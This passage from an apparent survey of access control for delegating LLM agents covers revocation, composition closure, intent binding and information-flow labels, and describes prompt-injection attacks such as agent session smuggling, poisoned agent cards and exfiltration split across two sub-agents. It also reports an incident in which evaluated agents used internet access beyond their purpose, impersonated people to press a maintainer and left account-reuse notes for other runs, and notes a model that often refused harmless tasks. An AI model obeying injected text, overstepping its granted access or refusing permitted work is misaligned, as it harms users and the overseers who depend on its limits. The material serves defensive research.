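For comparison, they built a default runtime that passes one broad bearer token to every agent and lets the model decide how to use it. Four attacks succeeded against it: misuse of a confused deputy, replay of a stolen token, escalation through injection, and takeover of a sub-agent. The broker blocked all four, along with 11 attacks on its own design, such as stripping a condition from a token. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 randomized scenarios in a synthetic world with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with the bearer token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop. Running it as a separate service would add network time, but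 probably much less than a model call takes.

The figures of 8,100 and 1.5 mostly reflect how the researchers built the test. A token that permits everything can reach the whole test world, whatever its size, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they assigned. The comparison therefore shows that the broker enforces a narrow grant, but not how narrow a real company's grants would be. The more useful finding is that a sub-agent's reach does not grow as the company adds systems. Random forgeries were unlikely to defeat a keyed hash, so the 200,000 rejections mainly rule out a careless mistake in the checking code.

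One attack succeeded because the broker accepted the stolen token when the attacker also presented the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi report this as an assumption of the design, which means binding is only as secure as the system that issues identities. They didn't test a live model, and they represented tools as abstract pairs of tool and resource, so a real deployment would have to translate actual requests into those pairs correctly. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield, and they haven't released the broker's code.

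An outside service, such as the news archive, may accept only its own kind of login. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) addresses this with a gateway that validates the delegation token, calculates the permitted intersection and exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that the service accepts.

### Expiry and revocation

The simplest way to withdraw authority is to let it expire. If R's token lasts ten minutes and the company loses confidence in R after two, R keeps its access for another eight. Shorter token lifetimes shorten this period, but they require more renewals and make the agents more dependent on the issuer.

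*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests a budget for requests made on withdrawn authority. An agent that makes v requests a second could make roughly v × (TTL + δ) of them, where TTL is how long a permission stays valid without a fresh check and δ is how long news of the withdrawal takes to arrive. At two requests a second, with a TTL of 60 seconds and a delay of 5 seconds, that is 130 requests, which might be tolerable for a news archive but hardly for payments.

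An agent's authority can also depend on its delegator still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat-bound credentials, under which a child agent's authority lapses unless its parent keeps proving it is running. If the company shut F down, R and S would lose their access after a limited delay, even if nobody could contact them. The drawback is that they would also lose it if F crashed.

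Explicit revocation can be faster, but it has to cascade, because withdrawing R's authority achieves little if S keeps what R gave it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a bank in which an attacker takes over a payment agent and the bank must revoke authority down a chain of three agents. Messages took ten time steps to arrive, and agents kept completing operations in the meantime. A single gateway would avoid most of this delay because it can check its own list of revoked tokens, but F, R and S are unlikely to share a gateway when they belong to different firms.

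### A sub-agent with two delegators

Cascading becomes harder when delegations don't form a tree. Suppose the company also has a purchasing agent, P, which hires R independently of F. If the company withdraws F's delegation to R, should R lose its access to the archive?

Liu and colleagues say no, provided that either delegation would have been enough by itself. In their model, an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unrevoked path leads to it from a root, meaning a source of authority that everyone checking the chain already accepts. Withdrawing a delegation e from a delegation graph G should therefore cut off exactly these agents:

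T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have a path from a root, and the backslash means "except for". With the company as the root, F, P, R and S are all reachable before the withdrawal. They are still reachable after the link from F to R is removed, because R and S have a path through P. T is therefore empty, and no agent loses access. If P had never hired R, T would contain R and S.

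One common shortcut is a tree cascade, which revokes R and everything below it and so disrupts P's work needlessly. Another is a cascade that covers only the company's own records, which can miss S because another firm runs it.

Handling withdrawals separately is also risky. Suppose the company withdraws both delegations to R. Together, the withdrawals leave R and S without any path, but neither withdrawal alone cuts anyone off. Software that checks each one against the original graph and then combines the results therefore revokes nobody. In random graphs with shared agents, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of the sets of withdrawals that Liu and colleagues sampled. A company is most likely to withdraw several delegations at once in an emergency, such as after someone steals a key.

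VERA also lets the archive check a revocation without consulting a central registry. The delegator's firm signs each delegation, and the delegatee's firm signs a list of the delegations it has accepted. An issuer couldn't make R's authority look revoked by leaving out the path through P, because R's signed list would include it.

Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of LangGraph workflows. In 320 test withdrawals, the affected agent had another delegation path, and VERA kept it active every time, whereas a tree cascade revoked it every time. The definitions guarantee this result, so how often agents have several delegators is more informative. Such agents appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input, and in 8 of 18 graphs extracted from other developers' LangGraph applications. These samples are small, and the researchers set up the workflows in the first one themselves, but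 such agents don't seem to be rare.

The rule would be wrong for a company that requires two approvals for R's access. VERA also doesn't deliver revocations to the services that need them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that a shared agent could use surviving authority from one delegator to continue work for another. They require an explicit transfer, which succeeds only if the surviving authority covers the work independently. R could then keep working for P without finishing what it had started for F.

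### Permissions that change while agents work

A token's contents stay fixed after the issuer signs it. If R's token allows reading until 18:00 and the treasurer leaves the company at noon, the token itself doesn't change. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, instead keep permissions in a graph that software can update while agents work. When an agent asks for a document, an engine looks for three things:

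- a person who may open that document
- a chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent
- an active session that places the agent in the right scope, such as a project or department

All three must exist at the moment of the request. Delegations can carry conditions, such as "for one hour" or "only inside the corporate network", which the engine also checks then. Suppose the treasurer delegates to F for an hour, F delegates to R, and R delegates to S. If someone deletes the first link, or the hour passes, R and S both fail their next check because every path to them ran through that link, so nobody has to find their tokens.

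Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their engine admits an agent, all three things exist, so removing the last such combination removes the agent's access. They also timed the engine's checks on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. With up to about 786,000 relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a few checks were much slower.

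Withdrawing authority this quickly requires a central service. Ibrahim and Li assume that the engine and the identity system belong to one trust domain that all the agents can reach, an assumption that suits F better than R or S. They also leave the exact rules for narrowing authority to whoever designs the policy. F's company could reasonably use a live graph for its own ledger and mailbox, and short-lived tokens for work that leaves the company.

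### Authority granted and authority usable now

Revocation is rather drastic when the company only suspects a problem. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the authority that an agent received through a delegation path, D, from the authority it can use at time t, E(t). In simplified form:

E(t) = D ∩ C(t) ∩ K(t)

C(t) is what the current containment mode (normal, restricted or "jail") allows on this branch of the work. K(t) is what policy allows, given the reported condition of the agent and of any agents above it that matter for the action. Because E(t) is an intersection, no report can give an agent more than D. When the problem is over, E(t) can grow back towards D without new credentials.

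A report can affect agents in both directions. If a monitor reports that an attacker has taken over F, policy can stop R from doing sensitive work even though R's own token is still valid. If the monitor reports that S has read a page with hidden instructions, policy might let F keep reading the ledger for the briefing but stop it from sending mail or drafting payments for that task. F's payroll work, on a separate branch, would continue. The company can thus reduce F's powers while F has a stranger's text in its context. However, this works only if the two tasks are separate. If they share a memory, the hidden instructions can reach the payroll work even though its permissions are separate.

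If a report that policy requires is missing or out of date, the default is to refuse the action. This is safer than assuming that all is well, but a broken monitor or an attacker who blocks its reports could then hold up legitimate payments.

Khan and Syed argue for five security properties from the definitions and work through a table of hypothetical decisions, but they leave implementation and all testing to future work. The properties are sound within the model, though some follow almost immediately from taking an intersection. The model also assumes that something else detects the problem, whether through an intrusion alarm or a falling trust score. A company could avoid relying on detection by treating all outside text as a warning, but an agent that reads the web all day would then spend nearly all its time in jail mode.

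### Work already under way

Withdrawing authority may not stop what an agent has already started. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a worker leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then gets a successful cancellation response, revokes the token and sees the local process exit. Even then, another worker can pick up the message and turn the reservation into a transaction.

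Each of the controller's three observations tells F's company less than it might hope:

| Observation | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| R acknowledges F's cancellation | R has accepted the request or tried to stop | S continues its part of the work |
| R's process exits | That process has ended | A job that R scheduled elsewhere runs overnight |
| The issuer revokes R's token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | The archive finishes an export it has already accepted |

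In Zhu and Wang's protocol, each provider sets up a "fence", after which it refuses any action that depends on the withdrawn authority. The provider also accounts for what it accepted earlier and for messages on their way to other providers. A coordinator then reports that the authority is finished, that it isn't, or that its status is unknown, and a timeout never counts as success. The protocol behaved as expected in all 17 test cases, but it can't certify a provider that offers no way to find out what it is still doing.

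Even a single framework can fail to stop its own agents properly. Khan tested six frameworks with small programs that involved no model. Five could pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause. For example, F might ask the treasurer to approve a payment and, while waiting, tell the supplier that the money is on its way. With live models, an action went ahead during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This seems less common in ordinary work, because the models made their changes one at a time on more natural tasks. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that holds every action until the person decides. In the tests, it blocked all the violations and added about a millisecond per write, but it can't control actions that bypass it.

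Faulty text is harder to contain once other agents have read it. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) gave a smart-home assistant a corrupted schedule. Blocking the schedule before the assistant read it prevented every faulty lamp command, but blocking it afterwards prevented none of the 13 per run. Their system records which agent read which output, so after an alert it can trace the text forward and stop only the actions the text has reached. It blocked all 13 commands while an unrelated automation agent kept working. For F's company, this would mean checking what F has read from S before relying on S's revocation. The method also requires an alert that identifies the bad text.

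Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that how much revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has got. Revocation can block a future read, but stopping a request that a service has already received requires the service's cooperation. If a payment request times out and the company then revokes F's authority, F can't retry, but the first payment may have gone through. The company should therefore keep the money reserved until the bank confirms whether it did. Revocation also can't recall information, so R's owner will still have the question that F sent.

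## Harm from actions that are each permitted

Suppose F's company has done all of this well. F can still read the ledger and send mail, because its job requires both. If F follows a hidden instruction in R's briefing to mail the cash forecast to a stranger, it makes one request to read and another to send. The policy enforcement point correctly allows both, so the stranger receives the forecast without F breaking any rule.

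### The same leak through two sub-agents

The forecast can still leak if the company gives the two permissions to different agents. Suppose F uses a ledger agent, which may read the ledger and write to a shared folder, and a mail agent, which may read that folder and send mail. Injected text gets the ledger agent to save the forecast as "newsletter draft", and the mail agent sends it out as the newsletter. This happens even though both agents have much less authority than F and the company has followed the rule of narrowing at every step. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same route for coding agents that share a workspace.

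*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes the smallest case of the problem, in which a forbidden outcome f requires two permissions, u₁ and u₂. If two agents hold one permission each, both pass a safety check because neither can reach f alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. A company therefore can't certify its agents one at a time and assume that the group is safe.

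### Composition closure

Muruaga proposes composition closure. Software outside the model records the types of action that agents take during a session, and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Suppose the company forbids the pair {read confidential data, send outside the company}. The briefing session might then go like this:

1. F asks to read the ledger. The record is empty, so the software allows this and records "read confidential data".
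2. F asks to mail the treasurer. No rule forbids combining internal mail with reading the ledger, so the mail goes out.
3. F asks to mail a stranger. This would complete the forbidden pair, so the software refuses.

Splitting the work between the ledger agent and the mail agent doesn't help the attacker, because the record covers the whole delegation chain.

The rule forbids a pair of actions in either order, which makes it stricter than it needs to be. If F mails a supplier in the morning and asks for the ledger that afternoon in the same session, the software refuses the request, even though the morning's mail can't contain anything F read later.

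Forbidding pairs of actions can also miss attacks. In one of Muruaga's test attacks, the agent reads some data, writes it somewhere else and then sends it in an internal message. A company could hardly forbid any two of these actions, since ordinary work routinely combines them. The software therefore also lets the company forbid longer sequences, such as (read, write, send internally). It refuses the last action if the others already appear in the record in that order, even with unrelated actions in between. Unless the company defines the action types carefully, this rule would also stop F from reading the archive, writing the briefing and sending it to the treasurer.

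*Sapien* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lists the sequences that an agent may follow. A tool call goes through only if the history plus that call forms the start of a permitted sequence. Instead of every harmful combination, whoever writes the policy has to foresee every legitimate way of doing the job, which is hard when the agent plans as it goes. *Sapien* lets a policy leave gaps for software to fill in during the task and have a language model judge some conditions. This makes policies more flexible but brings back some reliance on a model's judgement.

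### When the guarantee holds

Muruaga proves that composition closure works if every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types and the company's list contains such a pair for each outcome. No sequence of allowed actions can then produce a forbidden outcome, because the agents would have to complete a listed pair, and the software would refuse the second action once the first was in the record.

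The software must admit requests one at a time. If the ledger agent and the mail agent send requests at the same moment and the software checks both before recording either, it will find nothing wrong with them. Shared budgets have the same problem, so Wei and Xiong have agents reserve their spending one at a time. The list must also stay fixed during the session.

The hardest condition to meet is that the list is complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for the InjecAgent benchmark, the success rate of data theft rose from 0 to 39.9 percent. The lists were short, with three to nine pairs and at most eight sequences for each domain. A company can calculate what share of its known harmful outcomes a list covers, but not how many harmful outcomes it failed to think of.

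Spera would compute the list from rules about which permissions, taken together, make something else possible. The list can be very long. If a harm has ten ingredients and there are two ways to get each, there are 1,024 minimal combinations. (Spera also states that checking whether a given set is a minimal unsafe combination is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method very unlikely. This seems to be a mistake, because Spera's own fast algorithm can settle the question by testing the whole set and then testing it again with each member removed.) The company doesn't need the list to check a particular group of agents. It can run the algorithm on their combined permissions, although the answer is only as reliable as the rules.

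### Checking each action against the declared task

Composition closure can't stop an action that is harmful on its own. For example, F's scope lets it delete mail, so one injected instruction could make F empty the mailbox.

Muruaga addresses this with intent binding, which checks each action against a task declared at the start of the session. Whoever starts the session states the objective, the resources and types of action it requires, and any off-limits resources. They can also specify which actions are allowed on which resources. The declaration can only narrow the agent's scope, and the model can't change it. For the briefing, the treasurer might allow F to read the archive and the market data, write a document and send internal mail. A request to delete mail would then fail, even though F's scope permits it. A company unsure of its declarations can have the software log deviations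 at first and refuse them later.

Declaring a task can also weaken composition closure. If the treasurer asks F to send the quarter's balance to an outside auditor, F has to read confidential data and mail it out. When a declared task explicitly authorizes both actions in a forbidden pair, Muruaga's software lifts the ban on that pair for the session. An attacker could then use injected text to try to change the recipient.

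Wei and Xiong would define F's authority by the effects of its actions. F would have permission to disclose this balance to this auditor, and emailing anyone else would exceed it. Their model requires an accurate, signed description of what each call would do with its particular arguments, and they haven't measured how it performs in practice.

Intent binding doesn't make composition closure unnecessary either. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running the small open model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Without a guard, the agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still went over in 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented all the failures and blocked none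 of 120 harmless control runs. An agent running Gemma-4 never went over the limit, so the failure rate depends a lot on the model.

### Testing with a compromised model

Muruaga's evaluation covers 3,154 test instances, some of which overlap. The most informative part uses 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. Muruaga inserted the attack's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, instead of planting malicious text and checking whether the model obeyed it, as is usual with this benchmark. The model's resistance therefore did not affect the results.

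| Type of attack | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration (sending data or money out) | 75–100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
| Destruction (such as deleting files) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation (such as changing a scheduled payment) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without the checks, because the inserted call depended on something that wasn't yet in place.

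The zero for exfiltration is less surprising than it looks, because Muruaga wrote the forbidden combinations for these domains and, by the theorem, any attack that a list covers must fail. The result shows that the software enforces its lists correctly and that short lists can cover a public benchmark. It is weaker evidence of how the software would perform against an attacker who times the attack, spreads it over many steps or looks for a combination that nobody listed.

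It also isn't clear that stopping the attacks in AgentDojo requires a record of past actions. In a separate comparison, Muruaga ran Progent, a system that applies hand-written policies to individual tools. Neither system let any attack succeed, and agents completed slightly more tasks with Progent.

Hegelich and colleagues provide some evidence that keeping a record of earlier actions helps stop longer attacks. They wrote 12 five-stage attacks and 12 harmless workflows. Even an idealized policy tailored to the task missed four of the attacks because it had no memory. Their own system, which labels sensitive data and tracks it through shared files, stopped all 12 attacks and blocked none of the harmless workflows. The test is small and the system's designers wrote it themselves, but the four misses show that a good policy for single actions can fail to stop a multi-stage attack.

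The protection made agents complete fewer user tasks in Muruaga's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which covered 949 combinations of task and attack. Completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave that approval. A real person would take time and sometimes approve the wrong thing. In banking, the domain most like F's, completion fell from 68.8 percent to 50.0 percent without approvals, the largest such drop of the four domains. With approvals, it fell to 58.8 percent.

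### What still got through

Eighteen of the 609 inserted attacks succeeded. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the user's task. For instance, creating a calendar event counts as "write", so if the task involves writing, intent binding can't distinguish the event the user wanted from the attacker's. The other four were file deletions, which succeeded because the list didn't forbid reading and deleting in the same session.

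On InjecAgent, the checks blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4 percent of the 510 attempts to do direct harm succeeded, because each needed only a single permitted action. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through. Muruaga traces these to two export tools that the software had classed as "write" even though they sent data out. So the theorem also depends on someone labelling every tool correctly.

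Rules based on broad action types also cause false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs, such as requiring approval before money is moved. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They caught 70.1 percent of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs. In banking, they caught 97.4 percent of attacks but flagged 79.2 percent of harmless runs, because a banking agent's ordinary work is moving money.

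Rules based on where a payee's details came from could separate attacks from ordinary work better. However, with a simple version of such a rule, an attacker could plant one line of text and get through 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by accepting a payee only if the details came from the lookup that was supposed to supply them.

An attacker can also split the harm across sessions. F could save the forecast to a file today and mail it next week, when the record is empty again. Muruaga's software allows this by design. Wei and Xiong describe a similar attack on spending limits, where an attacker divides a purchase into several tasks and gets a new budget for each. They suggest giving the person a single budget that carries over from task to task.

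Keeping F's action record forever would work less well, because F would soon read the ledger and could then never mail a supplier again. It would be better to label the saved file as sensitive for as long as it exists.

### Leaks that appear only across runs

Suppose the treasurer lets F tell a supplier which payment dates are free, but nothing about the company's cash. The 10th and the 11th are both free. F offers the 10th when the company has plenty of cash and the 11th when it is short. Each reply is permitted, but a supplier who notices the pattern can tell when the company is short of cash, which F was supposed to keep private.

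Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks each run separately cannot catch this kind of leak without false alarms. Any single reply could have come from an honest agent that happened to pick that date, so flagging it would mean flagging permitted behaviour. A monitor that never flags permitted behaviour must therefore let every reply through.

Another test used nine language models as guards in a similar example about meeting times. When the models judged one action at a time, eight of them never blocked the leak in 30 trials each, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked it in three of its 30. When they saw both runs together, Llama-4-Maverick caught the leak in 17 of 30 trials, and the other eight models caught it every time.

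It is less clear how often agents leak in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't do so in any of 80 test episodes. A company that doesn't want to rely on the model's behaviour can have a separate process write the reply from the list of free dates alone. Without access to the cash balance, that process can't reveal it through its choice of date.

### Permissions wider than the task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a serious incident of this general kind in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents used that access to take 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst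 case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but a human reviewer refused.

The agents were trying to complete the task they had been given, and AISI describes no outside attacker who hijacked them. AISI has found no real-world harm from their actions. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

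The test conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to keep away from real people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

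The stated purpose of the internet access was to download tools, which doesn't require creating accounts or messaging strangers. Enforcing a declaration of that purpose would probably have blocked most of these actions. AISI also found that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that agents in later runs found and used them. Keeping a separate record for each run would have been less effective against this behaviour. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run, and it will require a justification for internet access in each evaluation.

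## Information sent to and received from a less trusted agent

Permissions determine whether F may contact R, but not what F should write to R or how R's answer will affect F. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate that can only allow or block access. It recommends adding information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and where it may go. Delegation needs information-flow control for both F's request and R's answer.

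### Attacks through conversations and agent cards

Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated both problems in October 2025 with a finance agent and a research agent much like F and R. A user asked the finance agent for an investment portfolio and then for a briefing on AI market news. The finance agent delegated the briefing over A2A to the malicious research agent, which asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions before answering. The finance agent's replies gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, the research agent inserted instructions into the exchange, and the finance agent bought 10 shares that the user had not requested. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the finished briefing.

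Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. A2A lets two agents hold a long conversation, so a hostile agent can adapt each message to the previous reply. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the protocol. The second demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew the finance agent's tools, but the first attack could reveal them. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in the wild.

An attacker may not need a conversation with the delegating agent. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, describes a booking agent that has already collected the agent cards of other agents it might delegate to. One card's description contains hidden instructions. When a user asks for a hotel, the booking agent's software puts all the cards into the model's prompt. The model then sends the user's name, travel details and payment card to the attacker before delegating the booking as usual. The demonstration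 shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does, and Keysight sells a product that simulates it. Cohen's *One Agent to Rule Them All* describes the same weakness, in which card text ends up among the delegator's instructions.

Delegatees can also be too trusting. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models available in July 2025. When a retrieved document told an agent to install malware, 15 of the models did so. When another agent asked them to run the same command, all 18 did. The test made it easy for attacks to succeed, because a model counted as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts worked, the agents had only minimal security instructions, and the second agent's only job was to run what the first one sent.

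The models in that test are now old, and some newer ones did much better in a related benchmark. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models working as an orchestrator with two to four sub-agents. Without added defences, 36.1 percent succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were both in the 2025 test. Only 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and none against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also often refused harmless tasks, which may partly explain its low rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. In the large public competition, where attackers could adapt their methods, some attacks succeeded against every model.

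### The classical rules for secrecy and integrity

In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out rules for protecting military secrets on shared computers. A program may not read data above its clearance or write to anything below it, because writing there could leak what the program has read. In 1977, Kenneth Biba reversed both rules to protect the integrity, or trustworthiness, of data. Under his rules, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy.

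*SPA* (2026) restates these ideas for language-model agents. Sensitive data should not reach anyone without authorization to receive it, and untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require trustworthy inputs. Applied strictly to the running example, the original rules give these results:

| Flow | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| F's question to R | Forbidden once F works with secret data | Allowed |
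| R's briefing to F | Allowed | Forbidden |
| S's page text to R | Allowed | Forbidden if R ranks above S |

Together, the two sets of rules would prevent F from asking its question after opening the ledger and from ever reading the answer. The same would happen with any delegatee the company trusts less than F. Useful delegation to a less trusted agent therefore needs controlled exceptions.

Recent systems attach a label to each piece of data so that software can decide when to make an exception. In *APPA* (2026), a label consists of the set of parties who may read the data, A, and a trust level, t. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps only the readers they have in common and the lower of the two trust levels:

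(A₁, t₁) ∧ (A₂, t₂) = (A₁ ∩ A₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Suppose the ledger is trusted and only the treasurer and the auditor may read it. R's briefing is untrusted, and the treasurer, the auditor and R may read it. If F combines the two in a report, the report is untrusted and only the treasurer and the auditor may read it. F therefore can't send the report to R, and shouldn't make a payment based on it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) uses labels for two checks. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) allows a message that passes either check. The treasurer can then tell F to send the balance to a new adviser who isn't yet on the list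 of readers, as long as F has no outside text in its context. *Flowsh* (2026) uses the same combination to ensure that secrets leave only when no attacker influenced the decision.

These checks would have stopped both of Unit 42's demonstrations if the finance agent's software had treated every message to the research agent as an action to check. The research agent had no right to read the user's history, and its questions had prompted the finance agent's replies. It had also influenced the decision to buy shares.

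### What F puts in its request

The simplest way to protect F's request is to treat everything F writes after reading private data as private. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) labels an agent's working memory this way. Under this rule, however, F couldn't ask R anything after opening the ledger, even the price of copper. F would have to write its question before opening the ledger, or have it written by a separate process that can't see the ledger.

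Another way is to make private data less precise before the agent sees it. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) puts a second model between a user's records and the user's assistant. The second model follows rules for the type of task, so a travel assistant might see "Paris area" instead of a home address. For F, a €4 million exposure in Poland could become "some business in Central Europe". The second model never sees messages from the outside agent, so the outside agent can't persuade it to reveal more.

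In travel-planning tests with GPT-5, outside agents obtained private information in 88.5 percent of attacks. The abstraction model reduced this to 29.3 percent, and adding restrictions on incoming messages reduced it to 7.8 percent. Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared the full system with a filter that either passed a piece of data whole or blocked it. In a subset of the attacks, 67.3 percent succeeded against the filter and 5.5 percent against the full system. The filter did badly because it let through data the task needed in far more detail than necessary.

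Some of the remaining leaks had the same cause, such as when an agent gave an exact amount where a range would have been enough. An attacker can also identify someone by combining several vague facts. R's owner might recognize F's company from its region, industry and approximate size, although each is harmless alone.

Hylak would rely more on the model's own judgement. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) gives the example of a roommate's agent that asks whether Hylak recently bought dish soap. Hylak's agent needs access to the order history to answer, but that access would also let it reveal the most embarrassing purchase there. Hylak predicts that agents will have to follow social norms about what to tell whom, because people would switch off agents that constantly asked for permission.

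Hylak is right that an agent's access to a record is a poor guide to which facts from it the agent should share. But GPT-5's results suggest that relying on a model's discretion was a bad idea in 2025, and F's company can write fairly specific rules for market research. The model's judgement seems more useful for requests that nobody anticipated.

### Lowering F's authority after it reads the answer

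The most direct way to make an exception for R's answer is to let F read it and then restrict what F can do. This enforces David C's rule of thumb in software. For the rest of the session, F would need a person's approval to make payments or send outside mail.

F can therefore prepare the week's payments before reading the briefing, but not after. Starting a new session restores F's authority, as long as no notes based on the briefing carry over.

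Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approvals this saves, using OpenAI's o3-mini on harmless AgentDojo tasks. An agent that had to ask before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark, counting only completed tasks. An agent that had to ask only when an action failed a label check needed 32.4 approvals and completed just as many tasks. The second agent finished 35.5 percent of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3 percent for the first.

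A person can also approve the text instead of each action. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user vouches for an e-mail containing a ten-item to-do list, and the agent can then carry out all ten items without asking again. This saves nine interruptions but makes the one remaining decision much more important. If a treasurer vouches for R's briefing without noticing a hidden instruction, F regains its full authority and may use it to carry out that instruction.

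### Accepting only answers in a fixed form

F can keep its authority if R's answer has no room for instructions. Costa and colleagues rank types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice from a short list a little more, and free text has no such limit. A company can then let F act on a yes or no from an untrusted source, but not on free text.

Suppose F asks R whether each of six markets is rising, flat or falling, which allows 3⁶ = 729 possible answers. A hostile R can choose the most damaging one, but none of them contains an instruction to mail the ledger to a stranger. The restriction strongly protects F from instructions sent by R, but it doesn't ensure that R's answers are true. If F automatically moves money whenever R reports a falling market, R can trigger a transfer with a single false answer.

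R will normally reply in ordinary sentences, so something has to convert them. Abdelnabi and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. A converter model reads the outside agent's message and fills in a form made for that type of task.
2. An ordinary program checks every field and deletes anything that the form doesn't allow, such as words in a price field.
3. The program replaces free text, such as a hotel's name, with a neutral identifier like "hotel_3". It puts the real name back only in messages to the outside agent.

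An injected instruction can mislead the converter, but the converter's output still has to pass the program's checks. In the travel tests, the full system reduced the share of attacks that manipulated GPT-5 from 55.3 to 3.3 percent. Across all three domains, about three-quarters of the attacks that still succeeded relied on valid offers that served the outside agent's interests, such as insurance add-ons that the user didn't need.

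False data is harder to stop. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that an invented price passes the checks if it has the right format, and that removing the sales talk around it may also remove cues that would have made the assistant suspicious. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar risk in finance, where an attacker corrupts one agent's analysis and a payment agent accepts it as legitimate. F's company would need a second source for any figure that could trigger a payment.

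Fixed forms work best when someone can list the possible answers in advance, so they suit prices and ratings but not an explanation of why a market fell. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes a looser firewall that admits some free text after an isolated model has checked it against the user's policies and the sender's authority. This allows richer answers, but the protection again depends partly on a model's judgement.

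### Letting an isolated model read the answer

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. One model plans and never sees untrusted text, while a second reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds labels and a program that enforces the plan. If the treasurer asked F for a summary of R's briefing by mail, it would work like this:

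1. The planning model reads the treasurer's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program to ask R for the briefing, summarize the reply and mail the summary to the treasurer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores R's reply in a variable that the planning model can't read.
3. The isolated model reads the reply and writes a summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable.
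4. Before the mail goes out, the interpreter checks a policy. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and the policy uses these records to allow or refuse the tool call.

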